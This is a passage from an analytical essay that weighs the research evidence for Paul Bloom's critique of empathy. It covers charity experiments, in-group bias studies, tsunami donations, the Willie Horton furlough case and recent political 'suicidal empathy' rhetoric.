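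This replication has its own weakness, because participants could imagine giving at most $5. The average offer was about $3, and many people offered the maximum. Someone who would have given $20 for one child and $10 for eight would have offered $5 in both cases. But the $5 limit didn't affect the ratings of distress, and they didn't show the pattern either.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. Identifying the victims changed how people felt but not how much they gave. The identifiable victim effect may seem so plausible because people who are moved by a photograph wrongly assume that it changed how much they gave.

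The largest recent dataset comes from an online game in which 257,000 people in 203 countries made more than 2.7 million choices about whom to help. *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* reports that the identifiable victim effect in these choices varied greatly with the people and causes shown, and often reversed. That would explain how a few small experiments, each using one photograph, could find a large effect that disappears with other materials. In *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, Bekkers (2026) objects that nearly all the choices were hypothetical and that the players had selected themselves, probably because they were already interested in giving. But he agrees that the 2016 meta-analysis is out of date and that later work has reached very different conclusions.

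As recently as November 2023, Small told the podcast Social Science Bites that putting a face to a need tends to raise more money than a statistic does. That may well be true of some appeals, but the evidence now favours an effect close to zero for donations in general.

This takes away one of Bloom's favourite examples of how empathy misdirects money. It also undermines the finding his critics use to argue that reasoning makes people callous, because if people give no more to Rokia than they do in response to statistics, there is no extra generosity for a lesson to reduce. The arithmetic result is weak support for the critics. It comes from a small experiment in which a brief, unrelated task was supposed to change a later decision, and experiments of that type have often failed to replicate.

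### Newtown and Darfur

Bloom's examples from the news don't depend on these experiments, but they can't replace them. The many gifts sent to Newtown after the Sandy Hook shooting are a poor example of a preference for one victim over many, since the shooting had many victims. They also don't show a preference for names over statistics, because the children murdered in Chicago that year had names and faces too, though most people had never seen them. So the gifts can't show whether people gave because the victims were identified or because of how many there were.

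Bloom also uses a comparison from Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the Rokia study. Slovic observed that the disappearance of Natalee Holloway, an American teenager, in Aruba in 2005 took up far more television time than the genocide then under way in Darfur. This comparison does set one named person against a great many unnamed ones. But Holloway was also American, her disappearance was a mystery with new developments, and reporters could reach Aruba much more easily than western Sudan. Because editors chose the coverage, airtime is also at best an indirect measure of what viewers felt.

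Slovic's explanation of why people ignore genocide is more careful than the comparison suggests. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, he denies that people are simply insensitive to suffering, since they go to great lengths to rescue someone in distress. He also denies that they care only about identifiable victims.

### How much of "innumerate" survives

The failed replications are less damaging to the claim that concern doesn't grow with numbers, and one of them supports it. Majumder and his colleagues didn't find that people give more for one child than for eight, but they also didn't find that people give more for eight than for one. They suggest that the lack of an increase is itself peculiar, because a larger tragedy ought to call for more help. The $5 limit makes their evidence weaker than it looks, but Kogut and Ritov's students had no limit and still offered about the same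 for one unidentified child as for eight.

The number of people in need affects giving more when donors see the numbers side by side. The blog Data Colada describes work by Hsee and colleagues in which one group said how much they would give for one needy child and another group said how much they would give for 20. Both groups offered virtually the same amount. When the same people were asked about one child and then about 20, they offered more for the 20. Fundraisers call this technique unit asking, and Moche and colleagues confirmed in their 2024 studies that it makes people more sensitive to the number in need.

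Evidence from real donations points the same way. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that projects on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where visitors see several appeals at once, raised more money when they seemed to involve more victims. The online game also showed the options side by side, and on average, helping at least six strangers outweighed helping even a relative. Bekkers notes that players could save more people without giving up anything extra themselves, so the game was an easy test of whether they would take numbers into account. But a 2021 study by Erlandsson, which Feldman lists among the mixed findings, didn't find a clear preference for the larger number across all the ways of asking.

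Most of this evidence concerns money, though, and Bloom's claim is about a feeling. A donor who feels equally sad about one child and twenty may still give more for twenty because she knows twenty is more. The most direct evidence Feldman lists about the feeling is a 2024 study by Gordon-Hecker and colleagues. It found that empathy depended on how much pain each individual was in but not on how many individuals there were, which is almost exactly what Bloom means when he calls empathy innumerate.

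The strong claim, that people care more about one person than about many, has mostly failed. The weaker claim, that the strength of empathy is a bad guide to how many people are suffering, has held up reasonably well, at least when people consider one appeal at a time. Bloom needs only the weaker claim, because he objects that empathy doesn't track how much is at stake.

But the remedy that has worked best in these studies is a comparison, and a comparison doesn't require anyone to feel less. Unit asking even starts by having the donor think about a single child. Like the orchestra's screen, it leaves people's feelings alone. (Whether one should go further and multiply concern by the number of people is a separate question.)

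It is also unclear whether compassion is more sensitive than empathy to the number of people in need. Feldman's list includes a 2022 study by Hagman and colleagues in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, which would support Bloom's case. But Khalid and Dickert (2022), in *Empathy at the Gates*, cite earlier research that found scope insensitivity in compassion and sympathy as well as in empathy.

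## Football fans who watch a rival in pain

Bloom also calls empathy parochial, meaning that it favours people who are close, similar or in one's own group over others in equal or greater need. This bias is easiest to see when the need is identical. In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010) had male football fans watch supporters of their own club and of a rival club receive electric shocks, which presumably hurt both groups equally. Daniel Batson, who ran the waiting-list experiment, was one of the researchers.

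### Taking half of a shock

According to Big Think, the researchers recruited 16 men from a fan club in Zurich. Each man met a supporter of his own team and a supporter of its main rival, both of whom were really students working with the researchers. He then lay in a brain scanner, and when one of the two was due a painful shock, he could take half of it himself, watch a football video while the other man got all of it, or refuse to help and watch him suffer.

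The men helped fellow fans more often than rivals, though the difference wasn't huge. By Big Think's count, they chose to watch the suffering in only nine of 144 decisions, so there was little sign that they wanted to see a rival hurt.

A man's left anterior insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain, became more active when he saw a fellow fan in pain than when he saw a rival in pain. The stronger this response was, and the more concern he reported, the more likely he was to take on some of the fellow fan's pain himself. Refusing to help a rival was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and with a low opinion of the rival.

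As in Sheri's case, the finding about concern is awkward for Bloom, because concern is closer to what he calls compassion than to empathy. A fan who cares more about his own side is biased even if he doesn't share anyone's pain.

### What the scanner can show

This kind of scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises where nerve cells are working harder, but it doesn't measure feelings. Researchers connect the anterior insula with empathy because, as *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* explains, it responds both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. But it also responds to disgust, uncertainty and a pounding heart, so activity there isn't enough to show that someone shares another person's pain.

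Researchers often interpret activity in the nucleus accumbens as pleasure, and in earlier work the region was active when people watched cheaters being punished. But it is also active when people expect a reward or are surprised, so the scans can't prove that anyone enjoyed a rival's pain.

The scans provide a measure that doesn't depend on what the men were willing to admit, and it predicted a choice that involved a sacrifice. But 16 people is a very small sample for linking differences between brains to differences in behaviour. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant correlation tend to overestimate it.

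An earlier study found a similar pattern for ethnicity. When Chinese and white volunteers watched a needle prick people's faces, their pain-related brain regions responded more if the face belonged to their own group. The pooled evidence is less clear. In *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, the extra response to one's own group during empathy peaked in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rather than the insula. Researchers usually associate the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex with thinking about other people's minds. Part of the difference may therefore be in how much people think about the sufferer rather than how much of his pain they share.

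### How much empathy, and for whom

Someone described as empathic may feel for everybody or mainly for their own side. Suppose one person rates his empathy at 5 out of 7 for both compatriots and refugees, while another gives 7 for compatriots and 3 for refugees. Both average 5, but only the second person is biased toward compatriots.

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, measured empathy for outsiders separately from empathy for one's own group. They asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. In all three samples, people with more empathy for the outsiders tended to have better attitudes towards helping them, while people with more empathy for their own group tended to have worse ones. This held after the researchers controlled for how much concern people generally feel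 for others.

These results bear more directly on Bloom's argument than the scans do, because they connect empathy with how people want to treat real groups. They also support his critics, since people with more empathy for outsiders were more willing to help them. Urging people to be more empathic could do good or harm, depending on whom they then empathise with. But the results are correlations, and a Hungarian may withhold empathy from refugees because he already dislikes them.

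The same three researchers had already tried to narrow the empathy gap in *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015). In three experiments, they assigned people to newly invented groups. When participants knew only someone's group, they reported more empathy for members of their own group than for those of a competing one. Short descriptions of individuals reduced the difference, especially descriptions of what the person was thinking or feeling.

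They worked by making participants less likely to notice which group each person belonged to. This is more like the orchestra's screen than like learning to feel for an opponent. It would be less useful in a stadium, where fans' scarves show which team they support.

### Do people choose whom to feel for?

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, disagrees with Bloom about why empathy fails. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, he argues that the limits of empathy often reflect people's motives rather than their capacities. On this view, the fan could feel for the rival but doesn't want to, and a good enough reason might change that. Zaki also thinks empathy is worth keeping because helping out of empathy has benefits that other moral action lacks.

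There is good evidence that empathy depends on what people already believe about the sufferer. *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* describes experiments in which the brain's response to someone's pain was weaker if the observer thought that the person had played unfairly in an economic game, or was being paid a lot to endure it. In politics, *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* reports that people empathise less with the other side, and connects this with their moral judgements of it. Some of the bias therefore seems to arise before the feeling does, though people don't necessarily choose it. A man who believes that rival supporters are thugs may feel less for them without deciding to.

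The psychologist Daryl Cameron, with Hutcherson and other colleagues, studied choice more directly in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019). They repeatedly asked people to pick one of two decks of cards, then showed them a photograph of a person, who in some studies was a child refugee. If people picked the empathy deck, they had to try to feel what the person in the photograph was feeling and describe it. If they picked the other deck, they had to stay detached and describe details such as the person's age and gender. Neither choice required them to give money or help.

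Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose empathy about 36 per cent of the time. If they had no preference, they would have chosen it 50 per cent of the time. They avoided empathising with happy people about as much as with angry or sad ones, so they weren't only protecting themselves from distress. In one study that offered imaginary payments, people wanted an average of 39 cents more for a turn with empathy than for a turn without it.

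Participants also rated empathy as more effortful and said they were less successful at it. In two of the experiments, Cameron and his colleagues changed that impression with invented feedback:

| What participants heard about their empathy | Chose empathy, first experiment | Chose empathy, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 50 per cent of people | 22% | 33% |
| Better than 95 per cent of people | 48% | 51% |

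Participants stopped avoiding empathy after a few words of praise, which is hard to explain if people avoid empathy because they are incapable of it. However, the photographs came with almost no information about the people in them. In an additional study that used short descriptions of events, participants preferred empathy to detachment.

Effort may not be the reason either. Two small studies from 2026 gave the same task to people with brain damage and to comparison groups. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, healthy participants found empathy more effortful, but those who found it hardest were not reliably less likely to choose it. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* also reports no reliable link between choosing empathy and how effortful or successful it felt.

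This evidence has a bigger gap for the argument about bias. Cameron's participants chose whether to empathise, not whether to empathise with a friend or a rival. Suppose a fan chooses empathy 60 per cent of the time for his own side and 30 per cent for the other. If praise raises both figures by 20 points, he empathises more with both sides but still favours his own by 30 points. Khalid and Dickert note that people are more willing to bear the burdens of empathy for family. This supports Zaki's view that motives matter, but it is also the favouritism that Bloom complains about.

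People also tended to avoid compassion in a similar set of experiments that Cameron later worked on with Julian Scheffer and Michael Inzlicht. Bohn reprints the abstract in *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*. According to the summary in *Pandora's Box*, people were more likely to choose empathy when the only alternative was compassion. If Bloom counts people's reluctance against empathy, he has to count it against compassion as well.

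### Bloom's answer

Bloom and Zaki argued about this in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In *Empathy and Its Discontents* (2017), Bloom granted "abundant evidence" that empathy can motivate people to help, but still held that compassion is the better motive. Zaki objected, and Bloom replied in a short letter, *Empathy, Schmempathy* (2017).

According to a New Statesman review of his book (2017), Bloom argues that people who hope to retrain empathy can't succeed, because other people's children will never move us as much as our own.

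That is probably true of children, but it sets a very high standard. Zaki doesn't need people to feel equally for everyone. If some encouragement led fans to help rivals half the time instead of a third of the time, the rivals would be better off. Parents are also an extreme case. Many people think they owe more to their own children, but few would defend letting someone suffer out of loyalty to a football club.

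Bloom has a stronger case if he means that the correction works worst where people most need it, and Zaki himself has reported such a difficulty. In *Addressing Empathic Failures*, Zaki and Cikara (2015) accept that imagining a stigmatised person's feelings can help, as it did in Batson's experiments on AIDS and homelessness, but add that groups in active conflict need a more nuanced approach. In competition, the bias can turn into pleasure at the other side's pain, according to the research reviewed in *Empathy During Crises*.

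None of this shows that compassion would do better. The Zurich fans who reported more concern for a fellow fan were more likely to help him, but the experiment provides no evidence that they felt as much concern for rivals.

### The tsunami of 2004

Simon Baron-Cohen thinks the response to real disasters contradicts Bloom. In *Making Space for Empathy*, his reply to Bloom's 2014 essay, he pointed to the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. People all over the world donated to help people of other nations and ethnic groups, and Baron-Cohen attributed these donations to empathy.

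ALNAP, a network of humanitarian organisations, puts the total given or pledged at no less than $13.5 billion. About $5.5 billion came from private donors, most of it from the general public, which is evidence that people sometimes give a lot to distant foreigners.

Bloom's claim is comparative, though, and the comparisons support it better. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Crisis Mentality* reports that private donors in the United States gave $1.8 billion after the tsunami and $3.1 billion after Hurricane Katrina the following year. The tsunami killed about 227,000 people and Katrina fewer than 2,000. That is roughly $8,000 for each death abroad and over $1.5 million for each death at home. Deaths are a crude measure of need, and some donors may believe they owe more to their compatriots, but the difference is enormous.

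Nationality explains little of the difference in aid between the Kashmir earthquake, the tsunami and the 2004 floods in Bangladesh, since the victims of all three were foreigners to most donors. Americans gave only $130 million after the earthquake. According to TerraDaily's *Tsunami Aid Worth 7100 Dollars Per Person*, aid for the tsunami came to $7,100 for each person affected, compared with $3 for the floods.

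The tsunami stood out partly because of the attention it received. Brown and Minty (2006), in *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, found that an extra minute of nightly news coverage raised online donations to a typical relief agency by 13.2 per cent of its daily average. Brookings' *The Tsunami Report Card* also mentions the rarity and size of the disaster, the holiday season, and the deaths of more than 2,000 tourists from over 40 countries. So even in this case, donors may have given partly out of concern for people like themselves.

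Empathy may also not have been the motive at all. The donation figures don't measure what donors felt, and compassion, a sense of duty or their neighbours' example could have led them to give the same amounts. The US government first pledged $15 million, then raised it to $350 million a week later amid criticism that it was being stingy. That looks more like concern for reputation than shared pain.

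This objection weakens Bloom's use of such cases as much as it weakens Baron-Cohen's. If nobody knows whether empathy led donors to give to Indonesia, we can't conclude that a lack of it kept them from giving to Bangladesh. Donors may also have considered who was to blame. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Donations to Disaster Victims*, Zagefka and colleagues report that their participants gave more after natural disasters than after human-caused ones.

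### Testing where the bias lies

Combining the football experiment with Cameron's cards could settle the dispute between Bloom and Zaki. Fans would choose whether to empathise with a man in pain, knowing which team he supported. The researchers would record how often the fans chose to empathise and how much empathy they then felt. On some turns, the researchers would pay fans the same amount for trying to empathise with a rival as with a fellow fan.

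Payment might make fans try as hard to empathise with rivals as with their own side. If they then felt as much for both, Zaki would be right that they could have done so all along. If they still felt less for rivals, the bias would lie in empathy itself, or at least in something that motivation can't easily change. Hein and her colleagues couldn't tell which was true, because they didn't vary how much the men wanted to empathise.

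To test Bloom's remedy, researchers would also need to compare fans who empathise with fans who try to feel compassion without sharing the pain, and with fans who simply decide how to divide the shocks fairly. If all three groups favoured their own side to the same degree, the problem would lie with the fans' loyalties, and replacing empathy with compassion or reasoning wouldn't solve it. If the fans who reasoned about fairness treated both men alike while those who empathised didn't, Bloom would have the evidence he needs.

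Outside a laboratory, nobody pays a fan to care about a rival, so he needs some other reason to make the effort. That reason can't be empathy for the rival, because he lacks it. A sense of fairness might motivate him, but if it were strong enough, he might help the rival without empathising first.

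## The Willie Horton case and victims' stories in politics

Politicians can influence whom voters feel for by choosing which victims to talk about. Bloom's main example is William Horton, a Massachusetts prisoner whose crimes became an issue in the 1988 American presidential election. Bloom thinks empathy for the people Horton attacked turned the public against a policy that was protecting others.

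### The furloughs and the election

A furlough is a short leave from prison. Massachusetts introduced furloughs in 1972, under a Republican governor, so that prisoners could see their families, look for work and get used to life outside. By the late 1980s every state had such a programme, but Massachusetts was unusual in including people serving life without parole for first-degree murder. In a survey by the Lawrence Eagle-Tribune (1987), a local newspaper, 45 states and the federal government said they wouldn't have given a weekend pass to a man with Horton's sentence.

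Horton was serving that sentence for a 1974 robbery in which a 17-year-old petrol station attendant, Joseph Fournier, died of 19 stab wounds. According to The Marshall Project's *Willie Horton Revisited* (2015), he still insists that he never killed or raped anyone. He had returned from nine furloughs, but in June 1986 he didn't return from his tenth. The following April, a Maryland couple, Clifford Barnes and Angela Miller, each came home to find an armed intruder. The intruder tied Barnes up and cut him with a knife over several hours, and raped Miller. Both victims escaped, and a Maryland court convicted Horton.

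The Eagle-Tribune ran almost 200 stories over the next year. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic governor, at first defended furloughs as a way to manage prisoners and prepare them for release. In April 1988, while running for president, he signed a law ending them for first-degree murderers. His opponent, George H. W. Bush, who went on to win easily, brought up Horton constantly. A political action committee with ties to Bush's campaign paid for a television advertisement showing Horton's police photograph and listing his crimes. Horton is black, and his Maryland victims were white. The campaign's own advertisement, "Revolving Door", didn't name Horton, but showed men in prison clothes filing in and out through a gate.

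Bloom told his Carnegie audience that the furlough programme "was immediately shut down", but the ban came a year after the attack, and the programme continued for other prisoners. Lorant and Tenaglia (1989), in *Furlough Program Annual Statistical Report, 1988*, count 3,218 furloughs for 646 people in 1988. This was roughly 2,600 fewer furloughs than in 1987, a fall of 45 per cent. First-degree murderers had been getting only about 400 a year, so most of the lost furloughs must have been ones that would have gone to prisoners the ban didn't cover.

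### Feeling for people who were never attacked

Bloom says it is easy to feel empathy for someone who has been raped, but not for "some statistical abstraction of people who would have been raped but weren't". He makes the same point with his vaccine example. In the version he told at the Carnegie Council, the sick girl dies and officials close the programme, although it was saving many other children.

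The people such programmes protect are harder to picture than the hungry millions in a charity appeal. A reporter could photograph a hungry person in Malawi, but nobody could find the child the vaccine saved, even years later. So the failure to replicate the Rokia experiment doesn't refute Bloom here.

But the missing victims would mislead even people who felt no empathy. A commentary from Marquette University Law School points out that a failed early release produces a horrifying story, while nobody can identify the people a successful programme saved. A voter without empathy who learned about prisons only from television would still hear a lot about Barnes and Miller and nothing about the crimes that didn't happen. That voter needs better statistics, which a lack of empathy doesn't provide.

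Bloom also makes the vaccine case easy by stipulating that the programme saves lives. Real officials have to find out whether it does, and a death is evidence about its safety. If a child dies in the first week, it may be sensible to stop for a few days and check whether a batch is contaminated. Closing the programme for good would be a mistake if officials had learned that it still saves far more children than it harms.

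### Did the furloughs prevent crime?

Bloom says that analyses "even at the time" suggested the furloughs were working and led to fewer assaults, murders and rapes. He is right that favourable analyses existed. Four months before Horton absconded, LeClair found in *The Effect of Community Reintegration on Rates of Recidivism* (1986), a report for the Massachusetts Department of Correction, that people who had been on furlough were less likely to be back behind bars within a year of their release. The 1990 edition found the same for every year from 1973 to 1987. Of the prisoners released in 1987, 16 per cent of those who had been on furlough went back, compared with 31 per cent of the others.

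The obvious worry is that officials gave furloughs to the prisoners who were least likely to reoffend anyway. LeClair tried to allow for this. From an earlier group of prisoners, he worked out which facts about a man's background predicted a return to prison. He then used those facts to predict how many of the men released in 1973 and 1974 would go back, and compared the predictions with what happened:

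| Men released | Predicted to return within a year | Actually returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1973, had a furlough | 25% | 16% |
| 1973, no furlough | 27% | 27% |
| 1973, all | 26% | 19% |
| 1974, had a furlough | 24% | 16% |
| 1974, no furlough | 26% | 31% |
| 1974, all | 25% | 20% |

On paper, the men who got furloughs were only slightly better risks than the others, yet they did much better. But a man's file doesn't contain everything that prison staff know about him, such as whether he has a family who want him back. In 1974 the men without furloughs did five points worse than predicted from their files. That could be chance, but we would also expect it if staff were keeping in men who were more dangerous than they looked on paper.

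The figures for all releases are better evidence, because choosing who gets a furlough can't by itself change the overall average. In both years, the men as a whole did better than predicted, so something seems to have improved. But furloughs may not have been the cause, because Massachusetts was also opening pre-release centres, which let prisoners move to lower security before they left. Between 1978 and 1979, the overall rate of return rose from 16 to 26 per cent, while the share of released prisoners who had been on furlough fell only from 49 to 44 per cent. Something other than furloughs must have caused most of that rise, and the earlier improvement could also have had another cause.

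LeClair called his evidence tentative and acknowledged that assigning furloughs at random would have been the best test. In *Does Incapacitation Guarantee Public Safety?*, Leclair and Guarino-Ghezzi (1991) later concluded that furloughs appeared to reduce reoffending, but they used the same kind of prediction table on men released in the 1970s. The furloughs may well have reduced reoffending, but Bloom speaks as if researchers had established that they did.

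Bloom's claim about murders and rapes goes further than the data. LeClair counted anyone who returned to prison or jail for at least 30 days, whatever the reason. He included only people the state had released, so his figures leave out crimes committed during a furlough. They also leave out Horton, whom Massachusetts never released.

The figures also have little to do with the furloughs that Dukakis abolished. People serving life without parole mostly stay in prison, so furloughs can't do much to stop them reoffending after release. According to state figures in Prison Legal News' *Statistical Description of the Massachusetts Furlough Program 1972-1987*, only nine first-degree murderers got out through commuted sentences between 1981 and 1986. The case for their furloughs was that they encouraged good behaviour and rarely went wrong. From 1972 to 1986, these prisoners had 5,554 furloughs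 and escaped 11 times. A voter could know all this and still think the furloughs were not worth one night like the one in Maryland. Bloom's argument fits the wider cut in furloughs much better, because many of the other prisoners would eventually go home.

Voters could also have pictured the people who lost out. The Marshall Project describes officers collecting dozens of prisoners at midnight from minimum-security prisons and work-release programmes and taking them back behind the walls. Some had spent years earning their places. A defender of empathy could say that the public debate had the same fault as Batson's waiting-list experiment, in which people imagined the feelings of only one of those affected.

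### Fear and race

Bloom assumes that voters were moved by what they felt for Barnes and Miller. Swanson disputes this reading of the Horton advertisement in *The Limits of Empathy*, with good reason. The advertisement showed the attacker's face. According to WETA's *How a Maryland Crime Shaped a Presidential Election* (2019), Bush's campaign kept the couple "at arms length" to avoid looking exploitative. But Barnes joined a speaking tour with a pro-Bush group, so some voters heard from a victim directly.

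Fear is at least as plausible a motive. In an analysis in *Candidate Ads*, the political scientist Darrell West found that 12 per cent of people who had seen "Revolving Door" named crime or law and order as the country's most important problem, compared with 5 per cent of those who hadn't. The effect was especially strong among women. Dukakis's campaign manager, Susan Estrich, recalled women telling her that the advertisement "scared the living daylights out of them". A woman who imagines an intruder in her own house is afraid for herself, which isn't the same as sharing Miller's terror. But women may also have felt more for Miller than men did, and people who already worried about crime may have been more likely to remember the advertisement.

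California's experience also counts against the idea that empathy for victims is enough to end a programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Prison Furloughs* (1988) recalls that in 1972, under Governor Ronald Reagan, a burglar on a 72-hour furlough murdered a Los Angeles police officer, and that furloughed prisoners killed people in two other counties. Reagan went on defending the programme as a model for the nation, though Californians could feel for those victims as easily as for Horton's. Dukakis's campaign also used a victim's story, in an October 1988 advertisement about a drug dealer who escaped from a federal halfway house and raped and killed a pregnant mother of two, but Dukakis still lost the election.

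The best evidence about race comes from an experiment in Mendelberg (1997). *Executing Hortons* recruited 77 white students at the University of Michigan who had scored very high or very low, relative to their class, on a scale of prejudice against black Americans. Some watched television news from 1988 that included a three-minute story about Horton, while the others saw a story about pollution in Boston Harbor instead. High scorers were more opposed than low scorers to policies such as affirmative action, by 25 percentage points among students who saw the pollution story and by 40 points among those who saw the Horton story.

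The Horton story didn't make students more worried about crime, and it didn't make those who were worried more eager for harsh punishment. We would expect it to do both if people had taken it simply as a story about crime. The result also differs from West's polling, perhaps because the students saw one news item while voters heard about Horton for months. The sample was small, and the experiment took place four years after the election. It didn't measure votes, or what anyone felt for Barnes and Miller. Mendelberg notes that there was still no evidence that the Horton story had been effective, although nearly everyone assumed it had.

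Later research on racial messages is mixed. In *Prime Suspects*, a study of local crime news, viewers who saw the racialised version became more supportive of the death penalty and mandatory sentences, and race had more influence than violence. A large study of political advertisements then found no racial effect. Mendelberg replied that its participants had barely noticed the differences between the messages, that the researchers had asked about race just before showing the advertisements, and that some people may never have received the right one.

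Bloom could answer that racism and empathy can work together. He says that white people feel more empathy for white victims, so a racist appeal might work partly by directing sympathy towards a white couple. This is possible, but it makes the case a much weaker illustration of empathy's dangers. If voters feared a black man and then felt for the people he hurt, removing their empathy might have left their fear untouched. There is at least some evidence that fear and racial prejudice played a part, while the argument for empathy's role rests only on the reasonable guess that people who hear about a rape feel for the victim.

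### Does empathy make people want to hit back?

Bloom also argues, with experimental evidence, that empathy for victims makes people more willing to hurt someone on their behalf. He credits Adam Smith with noticing this long ago, and gives a modern example: stories about the atrocities of Saddam Hussein's sons helped build support for the invasion of Iraq.

In an experiment, Bloom and his colleagues told people an invented story about captors in Egypt or Kenya who tortured and killed kidnapped journalists. Participants chose how the American government should respond, with options including doing nothing, negotiation, air strikes and a ground invasion. Participants who scored higher on a measure of empathy favoured more aggressive responses.

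Bloom gave no figures in the talk, so it is unclear how strong the link was. The researchers measured empathy but didn't change it, which leaves open whether empathy caused the aggression. Someone with strong patriotic feelings might both feel more for the journalists and want more bombing. A forceful response also isn't always wrong. To show that empathy misled people, the researchers would have needed to present a case where air strikes would clearly make things worse and see whether the more empathic participants still chose them.

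Buffone and Poulin (2014) came closer to testing the cause in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others*. In their first study, they asked 69 people about a time when someone had threatened or hurt a person close to them. According to PsyPost's summary, people who had felt more empathy were more likely to act aggressively towards the culprit, but only if the person close to them had seemed distressed.

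This result is weak. The psychologist Tom Farsides (2015) points out that its p-value was 0.09, so a pattern at least this strong would turn up about nine times in a hundred if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually want fewer than five. He also argues that the pattern in the data wasn't the one Buffone and Poulin had predicted, and that Bloom repeated their description of it.

In the second study, researchers led some of the 162 participants to empathise with a stranger who was competing against someone else. Participants then decided how much painfully hot sauce the competitor would get. Those led to empathise chose more when the stranger was in distress. This is a better example of empathy going wrong than the journalists are, because the competitor had done nothing wrong. But the results also depended on which variants of two hormone-related genes participants carried, and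 such findings from small samples have often failed to replicate.

The experiments also raise a problem for Bloom's preference for compassion over empathy. The University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014) describes the feelings behind the aggression as "warmth, tenderness and sympathy". Poulin told Medical News Today that "empathic concern, or compassion" can predict aggression on behalf of people in need. If so, a voter who cares about the kidnapped journalists without sharing their pain could support air strikes as strongly as one who shares it. Bloom's better safeguard is to ask what the strikes would achieve, which is equally useful to someone full of empathy.

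In the same talk, Bloom said that people with low empathy are no more aggressive than anyone else. This is consistent with his claim about retaliation, because empathy may stop us from hurting the people we feel for but make us more willing to hurt their enemies, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

### The political campaign against empathy

Bloom also applied his argument to immigration. In 2016 he described how Ann Coulter's book *Adios, America* told story after story about rapes by immigrants to make readers feel for the victims and become angry with immigrants in general. "Empathy can be weaponized, and it often is," he said. Since 2024, several writers and politicians on the American right have also warned against empathy, but mostly against empathy for immigrants and other groups that the left defends.

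In *Toxic Empathy: How Progressives Exploit Christian Compassion* (2024), the conservative Christian commentator Allie Beth Stuckey argues that progressives win support on issues such as abortion and immigration by telling one person's story and leaving out the people on the other side, among whom she counts the unborn child. In *The Sin of Empathy* (2025), the pastor Joe Rigney compares empathy to jumping into quicksand with someone who is sinking. He says a better helper would keep a grip on the bank and pull.

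Bloom could accept much of this. Stuckey's complaint about the missing person has the same form as Bloom's complaint about the Horton case, and Rigney's helper on the bank resembles the calm doctor Bloom's uncle preferred. But Stuckey and Rigney base their view of what is good for people on conservative Christianity, while Bloom judges mostly by the effects on everyone's welfare. They could therefore share his distrust of moving stories and still want opposite laws.

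The most successful version comes from Gad Saad, a Canadian marketing professor whose book *Suicidal Empathy: Dying to Be Kind* reached the top of a New York Times bestseller list in May 2026. Elon Musk had already helped spread the phrase in 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about "civilizational suicidal empathy". Politicians including Senator Mike Lee and Florida governor Ron DeSantis have also used it.

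Saad argues that people conditioned by their upbringing or culture to put empathy first can no longer make good decisions, and that whole societies can harm themselves in this way. He thinks western countries harm their own security and values by looking after illegal immigrants and other minorities, and he complains that American soldiers get much less empathy than immigrant gang members. He compares the West to the farmer in Aesop's fable who warms a frozen viper and dies of its bite.

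Part of this is a claim about consequences, which matters under Bloom's method. If a policy meant to help refugees did so much damage that the country could no longer help anyone, a consequentialist should oppose it. But the damage has to be shown with figures, as does the claim that furloughs prevented crime. A fable about a viper can't show it, because its premise is that the stranger is dangerous. A list of crimes by immigrants can't show it either, unless we also know how many immigrants committed none.

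Bloom and Saad disagree more deeply about how much outsiders should count. Bloom gives foreigners' lives the same weight as Americans', whereas Saad puts the survival and security of one's own society first. Saad thinks people feel too much for outsiders. In most of the experiments on group bias, people felt more for their own side, though Saad could reply that he is talking about politicians and activists, who may be different from the average Hungarian or football fan.

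Putting one's own people first isn't an absurd view. Vice President JD Vance defended it in 2025 with the medieval Catholic idea of an order of love, and Pope Francis criticised him. The theologian R. R. Reno supported Vance, arguing that we should love our family first, then our neighbours, community and country, and only then the rest of the world. Anyone who believes this can reject Bloom's impartiality, but they can't use his argument to support their own position, because it treats the preference for those close to us as one of the faults to correct. The ethicist Stephen Pope, who also reviewed Bloom's book, writes in *What ‘Suicidal Empathy’ gets wrong about the human person* (2026) that Saad's proposals for allocating resources "badly miss the mark".

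In his complaint about soldiers, Saad also objects to the wrong people getting empathy, rather than to empathy itself. Bloom would say that neither a soldier's medical care nor a gang member's sentence should depend on how much anyone feels for them. Other writers have stretched the phrase to cover almost any concern for others that involves sacrifice. The columnist Iain Macwhirter has used it for Britain's plan to cut its net carbon emissions to zero, although climate change is one of Bloom's examples of a wrong that people recognise without a particular victim to feel for.

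Stories about victims are still as useful to the right as they were in 1988. The Marshall Project's collection of articles on the case, *Willie Horton*, includes one from July 2024 about Trump supporters running their own version of the advertisement against Kamala Harris. During the 2026 midterm campaign, Trump brought up Horton twice in half an hour at a rally to portray Roy Cooper, a Senate candidate in North Carolina, as soft on crime. Bloom would ask how many crimes Cooper's policies had caused or prevented. Saad's warning about misplaced empathy gives listeners no reason to ask this, because the victims in the story are fellow Americans.

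## Training people in compassion instead of empathy

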